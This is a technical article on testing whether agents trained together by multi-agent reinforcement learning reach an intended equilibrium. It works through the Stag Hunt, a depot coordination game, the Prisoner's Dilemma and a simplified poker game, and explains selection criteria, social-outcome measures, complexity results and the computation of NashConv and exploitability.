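# Checking whether jointly trained agents have reached the intended equilibrium

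## What it means for learning agents to reach an intended equilibrium

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and learn by trial and error at the same time. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, but which behaviour earns reward depends on the other agents, which are also changing. Training can settle into a Nash equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Many games have several such equilibria, some much better for everyone than others. Training can also cycle without settling, or stall at a point that is not an equilibrium. Developers usually have a particular outcome in mind, and rising reward is not enough to show that training has reached it.

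The standard model is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s. At each step, all agents observe the current state and act simultaneously. The state and their actions together determine each agent's immediate reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy gives the probability that an agent takes each of its actions in each state. The joint policy π is the set of all agents' policies, and agent i's return V_i(π) is the total reward it can expect when everyone follows π. Many versions discount later rewards. The difficulties of the multi-agent case come from two differences from the single-agent model of ordinary reinforcement learning, which Garrido-Merchán (2026) identifies in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*: there is an action for each agent instead of a single action, and a reward for each agent instead of a single reward.

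The simplest way to train the agents is plain policy gradient. After each round of play, every agent i takes a small step:

$$\pi_i \leftarrow \pi_i + \alpha\,\nabla_i V_i(\pi)$$

Here ∇_i V_i is the direction in which a small change to agent i's own policy raises its own return fastest, and α is the step size. If a step would produce invalid probabilities, the agent moves to the nearest valid policy instead. The rule is "plain" because each agent treats the others as fixed, although they all update by the same rule at the same time. In practice, agents estimate the gradient from sampled episodes, so the steps are noisy.

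A joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i,

$$V_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

where π*_{−i} stands for the policies of everyone except i. A best response is a policy that earns an agent the highest return possible against the fixed policies of the others, and an agent's deviation gain is the difference between that return and its present one. At a Nash equilibrium every deviation gain is zero. At an approximate equilibrium none exceeds a small stated amount, epsilon. Every finite discounted stochastic game has at least one equilibrium in which policies depend only on the current state, as Arlington Fink proved in 1964. Whether learning agents will find one is a separate matter, and Garrido-Merchán puts some of the confusion in the field down to this. Game theorists mean by an equilibrium a set of mutually consistent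 policies, with no claim that anyone will arrive there, whereas reinforcement learning researchers tend to treat it as the place where an algorithm ought to end up.

### A Stag Hunt between two learners

The Stag Hunt, which comes from a story by Rousseau, is roughly the smallest game in which this matters. Two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. They can catch a stag only if both hunt it, but either can catch a hare alone. In the version below, hunting hare always gives a payoff of 3.

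| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

The game has one state and lasts one step, so each agent's policy is a single number, its probability of hunting stag. Call these p₁ and p₂. Agent 1's return is

$$V_1 = 4p_1p_2 + 3(1-p_1) = 3 + p_1(4p_2 - 3)$$

and agent 2's is the same with the labels swapped. The gradient for agent 1 is therefore 4p₂ − 3. It depends only on the partner, and it changes sign at p₂ = 3/4. Above that, stag is the better choice, and below it hare is.

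The game has three equilibria. If both agents hunt stag, each earns 4 and would earn 3 by switching alone. If both hunt hare, each earns 3 and would earn 0 by switching alone. If each hunts stag with probability 3/4, each earns 3 on average whichever it hunts, so neither can gain by changing.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, leave mixed equilibria out of their analysis as extremely unstable, because learning pushes both players towards one of the pure outcomes. That seems right in general, but *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study of players with human-like attitudes to loss, reports one pairing that ended at the mixed equilibrium of the study's own Stag Hunt, and describes the result as "quasi-anomalous".

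Suppose both agents start at the even policy (1/2, 1/2), which is what an untrained learner with no preference would play. Both gradients are 4 × 1/2 − 3 = −1, so each agent does better by hunting stag less often, and each step in that direction lowers the other's expected payoff from stag. With a step size of 0.1, both agents' probability of hunting stag falls from 0.5 to 0.4, 0.26, 0.064 and then 0, reaching both-hare in four updates. From (0.9, 0.9), the same rule reaches both-stag in two updates.

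Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute the slide to doubt. An agent that is not confident enough in its partner plays safe, which gives the partner reason to do the same. The confidence threshold depends on payoffs that neither agent receives at either pure equilibrium. If the payoff for hunting stag alone were 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 3/4 to 2/3. If that payoff were 2, the threshold would be 1/2, and the even policy would be exactly at the threshold.

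### Three questions inside one claim

Someone who reports that these agents "converged" might be claiming any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether a joint policy is an equilibrium depends on the game and the final policies, not on what happened during training. A checker holds one agent's policy fixed, looks for a better policy for the other agent, and then repeats this with the roles swapped. If neither agent can do better, the joint policy is an equilibrium, as it is when both agents hunt hare in a stag hunt.

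Whether an equilibrium is an intended one depends on what the designers want, which the game alone does not determine. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina et al., 2026) uses an outside criterion, such as total welfare, to select a target set from the game's stable equilibria. The criterion determines which runs count as successes but does not change the training. If the designers require a combined return above 6 in the Stag Hunt, the target set contains only both-stag, so both-hare fails even though it is also a stable equilibrium. Designers who worry about unreliable partners could reasonably choose both-hare instead. In a grid-world Stag Hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents that had settled on hare kept most of their return when their partner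 behaved erratically, while the return of agents that had settled on stag fell sharply.

How often does training get there? This is a question about the whole procedure, including the update rule and the spread of starting policies. A single good run shows only that success is possible. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a ceiling for games of this type. Write ε for the ratio between what an agent loses by leaving both-stag and what it loses by leaving both-hare. If the two starting probabilities are uniformly random, policy gradient finds both-stag with probability at most

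$$\frac{2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}{1 + 2\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2}$$

With the payoffs above, ε = (4 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, and the ceiling is 7/16, just under 44%. The true figure can be well below that. In their own Stag Hunt, Shcherbinin and colleagues found that 27.0% of a grid of starting policies led to cooperation under plain policy gradient.

### Why a flat reward curve answers none of them

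The usual evidence that training has finished is a flat reward curve, but agents can produce one at an equilibrium other than the intended one. The run from the even policy ends at the equilibrium with the lower return for both agents, even though its reward curve looks like successful training apart from a small dip at the start. Each agent's return goes 2.5, 2.44, 2.49, 2.82, 3, and then stays at 3.

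In this game, a return of 4 shows that both agents are hunting stag, because only that outcome gives 4. A return of 3 could mean that both are hunting hare or that they are playing the mixed equilibrium, which also gives each agent 3. Interpreting the returns this way requires knowing the payoff table. In the grid-world game just mentioned, team returns settled near 60 or near 20 depending on how risk-averse the agents were. A researcher who had seen only the runs near 20 could not have told from the curve that 60 was possible.

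A flat curve also doesn't show that the agents are at an equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 always hunts stag and agent 2 does so with probability 0.6. They earn 2.4 and 3.6, so the team average is again exactly 3, although either agent could do better by changing its strategy. If the step size has shrunk to almost nothing by then, their strategies will barely change and the curve will stay flat.

Neural policies can also stall because they usually turn scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes updates tiny once a policy is nearly certain to choose one action. Suppose agent 1 hunts stag 99.9% of the time while its partner hunts hare 99.9% of the time. If each policy has a single score and the step size is 0.1, agent 1 gets almost no reward for about three thousand updates, even though hunting hare would have given it a reward of 3 from the start.

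Policies can also keep changing while rewards stay steady. Garrido-Merchán ran a standard learning rule, multiplicative weights, against itself on rock-paper-scissors, starting near the equilibrium where both players choose each move with equal probability. Over two thousand steps, a measure of distance from that equilibrium rose from 0.036 to 1.202, and the first player's probability of choosing rock drifted from 0.4 to 0.138. Because the two policies rotate together, a log of their results against each other looks flat once the small swings average out.

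A return earned in joint training measures how the two policies perform together, not how good either is on its own. Another of Garrido-Merchán's examples shows this with a two-state game in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. The most the first agent can guarantee itself against a competent opponent is 4.737, but under one fixed pair of policies it earns 6.711 because the second agent makes mistakes.

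One curve covers only one run, so it cannot show how often training succeeds. Averaging over many runs can also hide the answer. If a quarter of them end at both-stag and the rest at both-hare, the average curve levels off at 3.25, a return that no pair of agents in the experiment is earning.

### What convergence theory promises, and what it leaves open

In *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved that, in stochastic games in general, a policy gradient run that starts close enough to a stable equilibrium converges to it with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, provided the step sizes are small enough. An equilibrium is stable, roughly, if the gradients at nearby joint policies push back towards it. The result applies to the policies the agents actually play, whereas many older guarantees cover only an average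 over time or the best policy seen along the way. It holds for policies stored as a table of probabilities, and Giannou and colleagues leave neural networks to later work.

Both-stag and both-hare are each stable in this sense, so the theorem applies equally to both. It gives no reason to expect one over the other from a start close to neither. Giannou and colleagues say this limit is inherent to the problem. A game may have several equilibria, each attracting its own set of starting policies, and it may also have attracting cycles. Noise adds to the difficulty because, however close a run begins, an unlucky series of samples can push it out of the neighbourhood, possibly for good. Only games with a strong overall structure avoid this, for instance those in which a single function tracks every agent's incentives.

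Where agents end up from an arbitrary start depends partly on chance and partly on the learning rule. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) describes self-play runs that began near the boundary between two equilibria and could end at either one because of chance in the game itself. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that in a two-stage Stag Hunt, the well-known rule log-linear learning settles on hare as its noise shrinks, while the theory predicts that a rule designed for the purpose settles on stag. *DICE* (2026) points out that for agents built on language models, too, a proof that equilibria exist does not establish which one learning will select.

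### Two meanings of "alignment"

"Alignment" has two uses in this area. It can describe where the agents have ended up, so that a joint policy is aligned if it belongs to the target set, or it can describe the direction of an update. Shcherbinin and colleagues use the second sense. Their "local alignment condition" concerns an extra term in the update that accounts for how an agent's policy affects what its peers learn. The condition requires that, near the target equilibrium, this term pulls the agents towards it. As a practical stand-in, they measure the cosine between the term and the straight line to the target. The cosine is 1 if the term points directly towards the target, 0 if it is at right angles to that line, and −1 if it points directly away.

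A gradient that points toward the intended equilibrium does not show that the agents are there or will get there. When both agents in the Stag Hunt choose stag with probability 0.8, the plain gradient points straight at both-stag, with a cosine of 1, but a pair frozen at these probabilities is not at any equilibrium. If the probabilities are instead 0.95 for agent 1 and 0.5 for agent 2, the first update direction is −1 for agent 1 and +0.8 for agent 2. Its cosine with the direction to both-stag is about 0.54, even though agent 1 is giving up stag slightly faster than agent 2 is learning to hunt it. After three updates with a step size of 0.1, both probabilities are below 3/4, and the run ends at both-hare.

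## Turning an intended outcome into a testable target

Before anyone can test whether training reached the intended equilibrium, the designers have to write down which equilibria would count. Shcherbinin and colleagues do this with a criterion W, which gives every equilibrium a number, and a cut-off τ:

$$\mathcal{N}_W^* = \{\pi^* \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{stab}} : W(\pi^*) \ge \tau\}$$

Here E_stab is the set of stable equilibria, and the target set on the left holds those that score at least τ. Both choices matter. In the Stag Hunt above, for instance, lowering the cut-off on combined return from 7 to 6 lets both-hare into the target set. (This cut-off applies to the true value of an equilibrium. Estimating that value from a limited number of episodes brings in errors of its own.)

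### Five criteria, two games

An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every agent earns at least as much there as at any other equilibrium. Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, depends on how much agents lose by deviating from an equilibrium. In a game with two agents and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two agents' losses from deviating alone is larger. Total welfare is the sum of the agents' returns, and equality measures how evenly they share them. If the goal is robustness to a bad partner, the target is the "maximin" equilibrium, where the worst return an agent could get from its action, whatever the partner does, is highest.

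The Stag Hunt separates only some of these criteria, because its two agents earn the same as each other at every equilibrium. We therefore use a second game, in which two delivery robots each choose a depot and earn nothing unless they choose the same one. The first number in each pair is robot 1's payoff.

| | Robot 2 chooses A | Robot 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 chooses A** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
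| **Robot 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both-A and both-B are stable equilibria. (A mixed equilibrium also exists, but it is unstable and worse for both robots than either of these.)

| Criterion | Stag Hunt | Depot game |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | both-stag | neither: the robots disagree |
| Risk dominance | both-hare (9 against 1) | both-B (16 against 9) |
| Total welfare | both-stag (8 against 6) | both-A (10 against 8) |
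| Equality | a tie | both-B |
| Robustness to a bad partner | both-hare (3 against 0) | a tie (0 either way) |

Designers who want the most deliveries and designers who want a fair split would therefore give opposite verdicts on the same trained robots. Designers can also combine criteria. If they require a total of at least 8 and at least 4 for the worse-off robot, only both-B passes.

Risk dominance and robustness are different ideas, although they agree in the Stag Hunt. If the payoff for a shared stag rises from 4 to 7, both-stag becomes risk-dominant, because each hunter would lose 4 by leaving it and only 3 by leaving both-hare. But hunting stag still pays 0 if the partner hunts hare, so it is no more robust than before.

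The learning rule may also favor one equilibrium over another. Garrido-Merchán notes that noisy independent learners tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the payoff-dominant one, and lists this as one of the differences between game theory and reinforcement learning. The agents' attitude to risk also affects which equilibrium they reach. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) analyses large populations playing a two-action game whose equilibria have payoffs of 4 and 3, with the lower-payoff one safer. In the long run, sufficiently risk-averse agents select the safer equilibrium, and sufficiently risk-seeking agents select the higher-payoff one. Designers who pick payoff dominance as W may therefore be choosing a target that their training rule makes less likely.

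### Which kind of equilibrium

The definition above assumes that the solution concept is Nash equilibrium, but there are others, and testing against the wrong one can give the wrong answer.

In a correlated equilibrium, a third party draws a joint action at random and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent can gain by disobeying. Suppose both robots see the same coin and go to A on heads and B on tails. They always meet, and their payoffs average 6.5 and 2.5. Suppose the tester ignores the coin and records only that each robot visits each depot half the time. Two robots that chose independently at those rates would miss each other half the time, and robot 1 would earn 3.25. It could raise that to 4.5 by always going to A, so the tester would report a deviation gain of 1.25 where none exists. Keeping the signal in what the agents observe avoids this error. A looser version, the coarse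 correlated equilibrium, requires only that no agent would gain by deciding to disobey before it hears its instruction. Garrido-Merchán points out that self-play with no-regret learning rules reaches the coarse version, although people often say it reaches the stricter one.

Nash equilibrium also rules out only profitable deviations by a single agent. In a strong Nash equilibrium, no group of agents, including the whole set, can change policies together so that every member gains. Both-hare fails this test because two hunters who switched to stag together would each gain 1. Both-A and both-B pass because any joint switch between them hurts one robot. The stricter standard makes sense if the agents can communicate or share an owner, but some games have no strong equilibrium.

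A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a joint policy that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points the agents never visit when they follow it. Garrido-Merchán equates this requirement with the principle of optimality in reinforcement learning, under which an optimal policy must also be optimal from every later state. Subgame perfection matters whenever agents support good behaviour with threats, as in the next game.

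### Why "high cooperation" is not yet a target

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Defecting earns an agent more whatever its partner does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium in a single round. In the repeated version, the agents play indefinitely, and each round's reward is worth 0.9 times that of the round before.

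If two agents cooperate unconditionally, each has a return of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. An agent that switched to permanent defection would earn 5 every round, for a return of 50. The deviation gain is 20, so this joint policy is not an equilibrium, and changing the discount factor would not make it one.

Two agents that cooperate until one defects, and then both defect forever, also get a return of 30 each. An agent that deviates earns 5 once and then 1 per round, for a return of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. This is 16 less than it would get by cooperating, so the joint policy is an equilibrium, and it remains one for any discount factor of at least 1/2.

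Both pairs cooperate in every round, so their logs are identical and both meet a target of "at least 95% cooperation". Yet one pair would stop cooperating once either agent explored defection for long enough to learn from it. The pairs differ in what the agents would do after a defection, so a tester has to provoke one to tell them apart.

Subgame perfection further distinguishes among the reciprocal policies. Two agents playing tit-for-tat, each copying the other's last move, are at a Nash equilibrium at this discount factor. But if one defects once by accident and the other retaliates as the rule requires, the two alternate between exploiting and being exploited, and the retaliator's return from that point is about 26.3. If it forgave the defection, its return would be 30. Because the agent would do better not to carry out the threat that sustains the equilibrium, the equilibrium is not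 subgame perfect.

The target should also specify the horizon and epsilon. If both agents know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Every Nash equilibrium of that game has defection throughout, so a cooperative target set is empty. Defecting against a cooperator gains 2 per round, so a tester who set epsilon to 2 per round would count unconditional cooperation as an approximate equilibrium. A usable target for this game might be cooperation in at least 95% of rounds, at a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, with epsilon well below 2 per round.

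### When several equilibria are equally good

Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria. They have the same welfare, equality and risk, so no criterion based on payoffs can distinguish them. The sensible target is the class of equilibria that differ only in how the actions are labelled, and a run succeeds if it reaches any of them.

These classes grow quickly. A sender and a receiver with three messages for three meanings have six possible perfect codes. If they come from separate runs that each settled on a code at random, they will understand each other one time in three on average, even though both runs succeeded. Garrido-Merchán traces the difficulty to the common shortcut of treating a team of agents as a single planner choosing joint actions. The shortcut gives the right optimal value but does not specify which of several optimal joint actions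 each agent will pick.

If agents will be deployed only with the partners they trained with, any equilibrium in the class is acceptable. But cars that must share British roads need the one in which everyone drives on the left, so the target must specify that equilibrium.

### Measures of social outcomes

In a team game, where all agents receive the same reward, the choice of measure is easy because only the common reward is available, as *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes. Games with mixed motives need more. The usual measures come from work on sequential social dilemmas, which are games that stretch the conflict between individual and group interest over many steps. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, defined efficiency U, equality E and sustainability S:

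$$U=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R^i}{T}\right] \qquad E=1-\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R^i-R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i} \qquad S=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_i t^i\right]$$

N is the number of agents, R^i is agent i's total reward over an episode of T steps, and t^i is the average time step at which it collects reward. E is one minus the Gini coefficient, an economic measure of inequality. A fourth measure, peace, counts the steps that agents spend unaffected by the "time-out beam", which an agent can use to remove another from the game for 25 steps.

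Perolat and colleagues trained agents to gather apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. At first the agents moved at random and did well. After about 900 episodes they harvested so fast that they stripped the orchard, and at the low point they gathered less than half as many apples as when they started. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered and slightly passed their original levels, but peace steadily declined. The agents had learned to remove one another with a beam, which left fewer of them harvesting. A target set defined by efficiency (U) alone would count both this outcome and peaceful restraint as successes.

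The other measures have gaps too. E ignores the level of reward, so agents that all receive equally little reward score a perfect 1. Its minimum with non-negative rewards is 1/N, which makes groups of different sizes hard to compare. In the depot game, for example, both-A scores 0.6, but the minimum for two robots is 0.5. S depends on when rewards arrive, not how many there are, so a group that picked one apple each on the last step would score close to the maximum. In the first phase of the apple experiment, peace rose because the agents stopped using the beam, even though sustainability was already falling.

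Later studies filled some of these gaps. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) also counts the waste cells cleaned in a game where agents must clean up waste before apples will grow. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds the equality of labour, which detects when a group shares its apples evenly but one agent does all the cleaning. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which studies language-model agents sharing a resource, measures efficiency against the greatest harvest the resource could sustain, a reference point that U lacks. It also records how long the resource survives and how often agents take more than the sustainable amount.

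These measures all describe what the agents did. They do not show whether an agent could have gained by acting differently, so they can serve as W but cannot replace the equilibrium condition.

### The target set may be empty

Once the designers have fixed W and τ, they will want to know whether any equilibrium of the game qualifies. In *Nash and Correlated Equilibria* (1989), Gilboa and Zemel proved that deciding whether a game has a Nash equilibrium giving every player at least a stated payoff is NP-hard. No known method answers such questions in reasonable time for every large game, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (2002), Conitzer and Sandholm showed the same for total welfare, even in symmetric two-player games. Their later paper, *New complexity results about Nash equilibria* (2008), showed that unless P = NP, no fast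 method can guarantee finding an equilibrium with even a fixed fraction of the best equilibrium welfare.

The 2008 proof turns a logical formula with n variables into a game. Each player can declare a variable true or false, challenge a variable, challenge one of the formula's clauses, or take a fallback action. If some assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, the game has an equilibrium in which both players mix evenly over those values and earn n − 1 each. If an assignment leaves a clause unsatisfied, mixing over its values is not an equilibrium, because a player can earn n by challenging that clause. The only equilibrium that exists for every formula is the one where both players take the fallback action and earn a tiny amount each. Deciding whether the game has an equilibrium where each player earns n − 1 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied,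 a standard NP-hard problem. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same construction to show that deciding whether a strong Nash equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

These are worst-case results, and many games are still easy. The good equilibria in the proof are also mixed, and in a one-shot game a mixed equilibrium cannot be stable in the sense that Shcherbinin and colleagues require. An agent that mixes is indifferent between its actions, so if it alone drifts, no gradient pushes it back. A tester with the full payoff table can therefore find every stable candidate by checking each combination of pure actions. The search becomes hard again in stochastic games. With two actions in each of 20 states, one agent has more than a million pure policies, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is PSPACE-hard, so it can be even harder than the NP problems.

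Finding the best correlated equilibrium can sometimes reveal that the target set is empty. Gilboa and Zemel show that this equilibrium is easy to compute from a payoff table, because the conditions that define correlated equilibria are linear inequalities. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so if the best correlated equilibrium falls short of τ, the target set is empty. If it reaches τ, the target set may still be empty. This test needs the whole table, which is usually too large to write out for games with many agents. For such games, *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) proves that maximising welfare is hard even over coarse correlated equilibria.

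If none of a hundred training runs reaches the target, the training rule may be poor or the game may have no qualifying equilibrium, and a tester cannot tell which from the runs alone. A single verified example of a qualifying equilibrium would show that one exists, even if someone built it by hand and no learner ever found it. Designers who can construct one before training can then attribute a failure to the training.

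### Who chooses the criterion

Shcherbinin and colleagues object that their own framework takes W as given, although the possible criteria can conflict and choosing between them is a question of values. The objection seems right, because we can't determine whether 9 and 1 is a better outcome for the robots than 4 and 4 by measuring gradients or deviation gains.

The testing is still not arbitrary, because once W and τ are fixed, whether a joint policy belongs to the target set is a matter of fact. People who disagree about W can still agree that a run ended at both-A. Testers can also report the verdict under several criteria, which shows whether the disagreement affects the result. But they should not choose W after seeing where training ended. In the depot game, which has two equilibria, a developer could then call either outcome a success, by citing total welfare if the robots end at A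 and fairness if they end at B.

Even a minimal criterion, such as rejecting any equilibrium that leaves every agent worse off than another equilibrium would, is a value judgement. It rejects the both-hare equilibrium, which cautious designers may want. Every criterion here also counts only the agents' own returns, so two pricing agents that learned to keep prices high could score well on efficiency, equality and sustainability even though their customers pay more.

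## Computing the gain from deviating exactly

A joint policy belongs to the target set only if it is an equilibrium, and measures of welfare and fairness cannot establish that. A checker can test it directly by computing every agent's deviation gain, and can do so exactly if the game is small enough to search completely.

### Deviation gain, NashConv and exploitability

Lockhart, Lanctot and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent*, write agent i's deviation gain as

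$$\delta_i(\pi) = \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)$$

The gain is never negative, because the agent always has the option of keeping its present policy. NashConv is the sum over all agents:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \delta_i(\pi)$$

It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's return J is the other's loss, the two present returns cancel out of the sum. Exploitability is half of what remains:

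$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

This is what a worst-case opponent would win per game, on average, if it played each side half the time.

Papers define "exploitability" differently. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses the term for the whole sum, for any number of players, so its value for a two-player zero-sum game is twice the one defined here.

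Deviation gains also depend on the payoff scale, as *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium* points out. If the Stag Hunt's payoffs were expressed in cents instead of dollars, every gain would be a hundred times larger, with no change in behaviour. Any reported gap should therefore include the range of payoffs. NashConv is also a total, so a value of 1.0 could mean ten agents with gains of 0.1 or a single agent with a gain of 1.0. To test for an approximate equilibrium, the checker should compare epsilon with the largest individual gain.

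### The gap in the Stag Hunt

A mixed policy earns a weighted average of what its pure actions earn, so some pure action is always a best response. In the Stag Hunt the checker has only two numbers to compare: against a partner who hunts stag with probability p₂, stag pays 4p₂ and hare pays 3. Agent 1's deviation gain is therefore

$$\delta_1 = \max(4p_2,\, 3) - \big[3 + p_1(4p_2 - 3)\big]$$

If both agents hunt stag with probability 0.9, each has an expected payoff of 3.54. Always hunting stag would yield 3.6, so each could gain 0.06 and NashConv is 0.12. If the probability is 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 2.5. Hare is then the better choice and yields 3, so each could gain 0.5 and NashConv is 1.0.

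| Each agent's probability of stag | Return to each | Deviation gain of each | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 3.54 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

NashConv does show that the agents behind the flat reward curve described earlier are not at an equilibrium. Agent 1 always hunts stag, agent 2 does so with probability 0.6, and the average return is 3, but agent 1 could gain 0.6 by deviating and agent 2 could gain 0.4. However, NashConv is zero at both-stag, at both-hare and at the unstable mixed point, so it cannot be used to distinguish the intended equilibrium from the other two.

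NashConv can also fall as the agents move away from the target. It is lower at 0.8 than at 0.9, although 0.9 is closer to both-stag. This matters if someone uses NashConv as a training objective, as Lockhart and colleagues and Martin and Sandholm do in different ways. From 0.8, plain policy gradient leads to both-stag, but small steps of ordinary gradient descent on NashConv would lead back to the mixed equilibrium at 0.75.

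The checker must also recompute the best response whenever the policies change. Martin and Sandholm note that a small change in the other players' strategies can cause a large jump in the best response. In the Stag Hunt, this jump occurs when the partner's probability of hunting stag crosses 3/4. If a checker found "always hunt stag" as the best response to an early version of the partner and reused it after that probability had fallen to 0.5, it would measure a loss of 0.5, although the true deviation gain is 0.5.

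### Working backwards through a game tree

Most games last more than one step, and a deviating agent may want to change its action at many steps. If the agents can see everything, the checker starts at the end of the game and works backward. When chance or another agent moves, the checker averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their known probabilities. When the deviating agent moves, the checker takes the highest value and records the action that leads to it. The value at the start of the game is the best-response return.

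With hidden information, this procedure would let the agent act on things it cannot see. The procedure must instead group all the histories that look the same to the agent into an information set, also called an information state, and have the agent act the same way throughout each set.

A simplified poker game shows the steps. Two players each put one chip in the pot, and player 1 looks at a card that is high or low with equal probability. Player 1 can check, which ends the betting, or bet a second chip. Player 2 never sees the card. It can respond to a bet by folding and losing its first chip, or by calling and putting in a second. If nobody folds, player 1 wins the pot with a high card and player 2 wins it with a low one.

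Suppose that, after training, player 1 always bets a high card and bluffs with half of its low cards, while player 2 calls half of all bets. The checker finds player 2's best response as follows:

1. Work out how likely each history is, given the card and player 1's policy. A bet with a high card has probability 0.5 and a bet with a low card has probability 0.25. These are called reach probabilities. They leave out player 2's own choices, since those are what the checker is solving for.
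2. Weight each payoff by its reach probability. Calling is worth 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 2 = −0.5 to player 2, and folding is worth 0.75 × (−1) = −0.75.
3. Choose one action for the whole information set. Calling loses less, so player 2 should always call.
4. Add the branch in which player 1 checks a low card, worth 0.25 × 1. The best-response return is −0.25.

Player 2's current return is −0.375, so its deviation gain is 0.125. Player 1 sees its card, so it has two information sets. Betting is the better action in both and would raise its return from 0.375 to 0.5, a gain of 0.125. NashConv is 0.25 and exploitability is 0.125.

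If the checker had skipped the grouping, player 2 could have folded against high cards and called against low ones, for an apparent gain of 0.625. The same mistake would make a true equilibrium look exploitable. At this game's equilibrium, player 1 bluffs with a third of its low cards and player 2 calls two-thirds of bets. A checker who let player 2 see player 1's card would report a gain of 0.5.

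The backward order relies on perfect recall, an assumption that Lockhart and colleagues state explicitly. Players never forget what they have observed, so an agent's information sets form their own tree, and the checker can settle the last decisions before the earlier ones.

Some stochastic games have no last step. But once the other agents' policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem, which standard methods solve by repeating the backward step until the values stop changing. If the other agents react to the past, the state has to include whatever they react to. For the Prisoner's Dilemma agents that defect forever after one defection, for example, the state must include whether anyone has defected yet.

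### Making the calculation affordable

The tree walk visits each game state once, which takes too long in large games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that a computer examining three billion states per second would need ten years to visit them all.

Johanson and colleagues cut this to 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors, without approximating anything. The main idea was to walk a smaller tree that contains only what an outside observer would see, such as the bets and the shared cards. A player cannot see the opponent's hand, so the player's reach probabilities are the same whatever the opponent holds. The program can compute them once and reuse them for up to 1,326 hands. They estimated that this change alone may have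 made the calculation 110 times faster. They also sorted hands by strength to avoid comparing every pair, treated equivalent suits as one, and split the tree into 24,570 parts that could run in parallel.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) provides code that computes the exact gain from deviating in five two-player zero-sum games. In Liar's Dice, players roll dice in secret and bid on the combined result. The other four games are classical and "abrupt" versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, with each player's moves hidden from the other. In Hex, players try to connect opposite edges of a board. A player who tries an occupied cell picks again in the classical versions but loses the turn in the abrupt ones.

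| Game | States | Information states | Value to the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice (two five-sided dice each) | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex, 3×3 | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex, 3×3 | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

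The value is the first player's expected return at equilibrium, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In 3×3 Dark Hex the first player can always win, so at equilibrium the second player loses every game. Its deviation gain is still zero, which can't be determined from its rewards alone.

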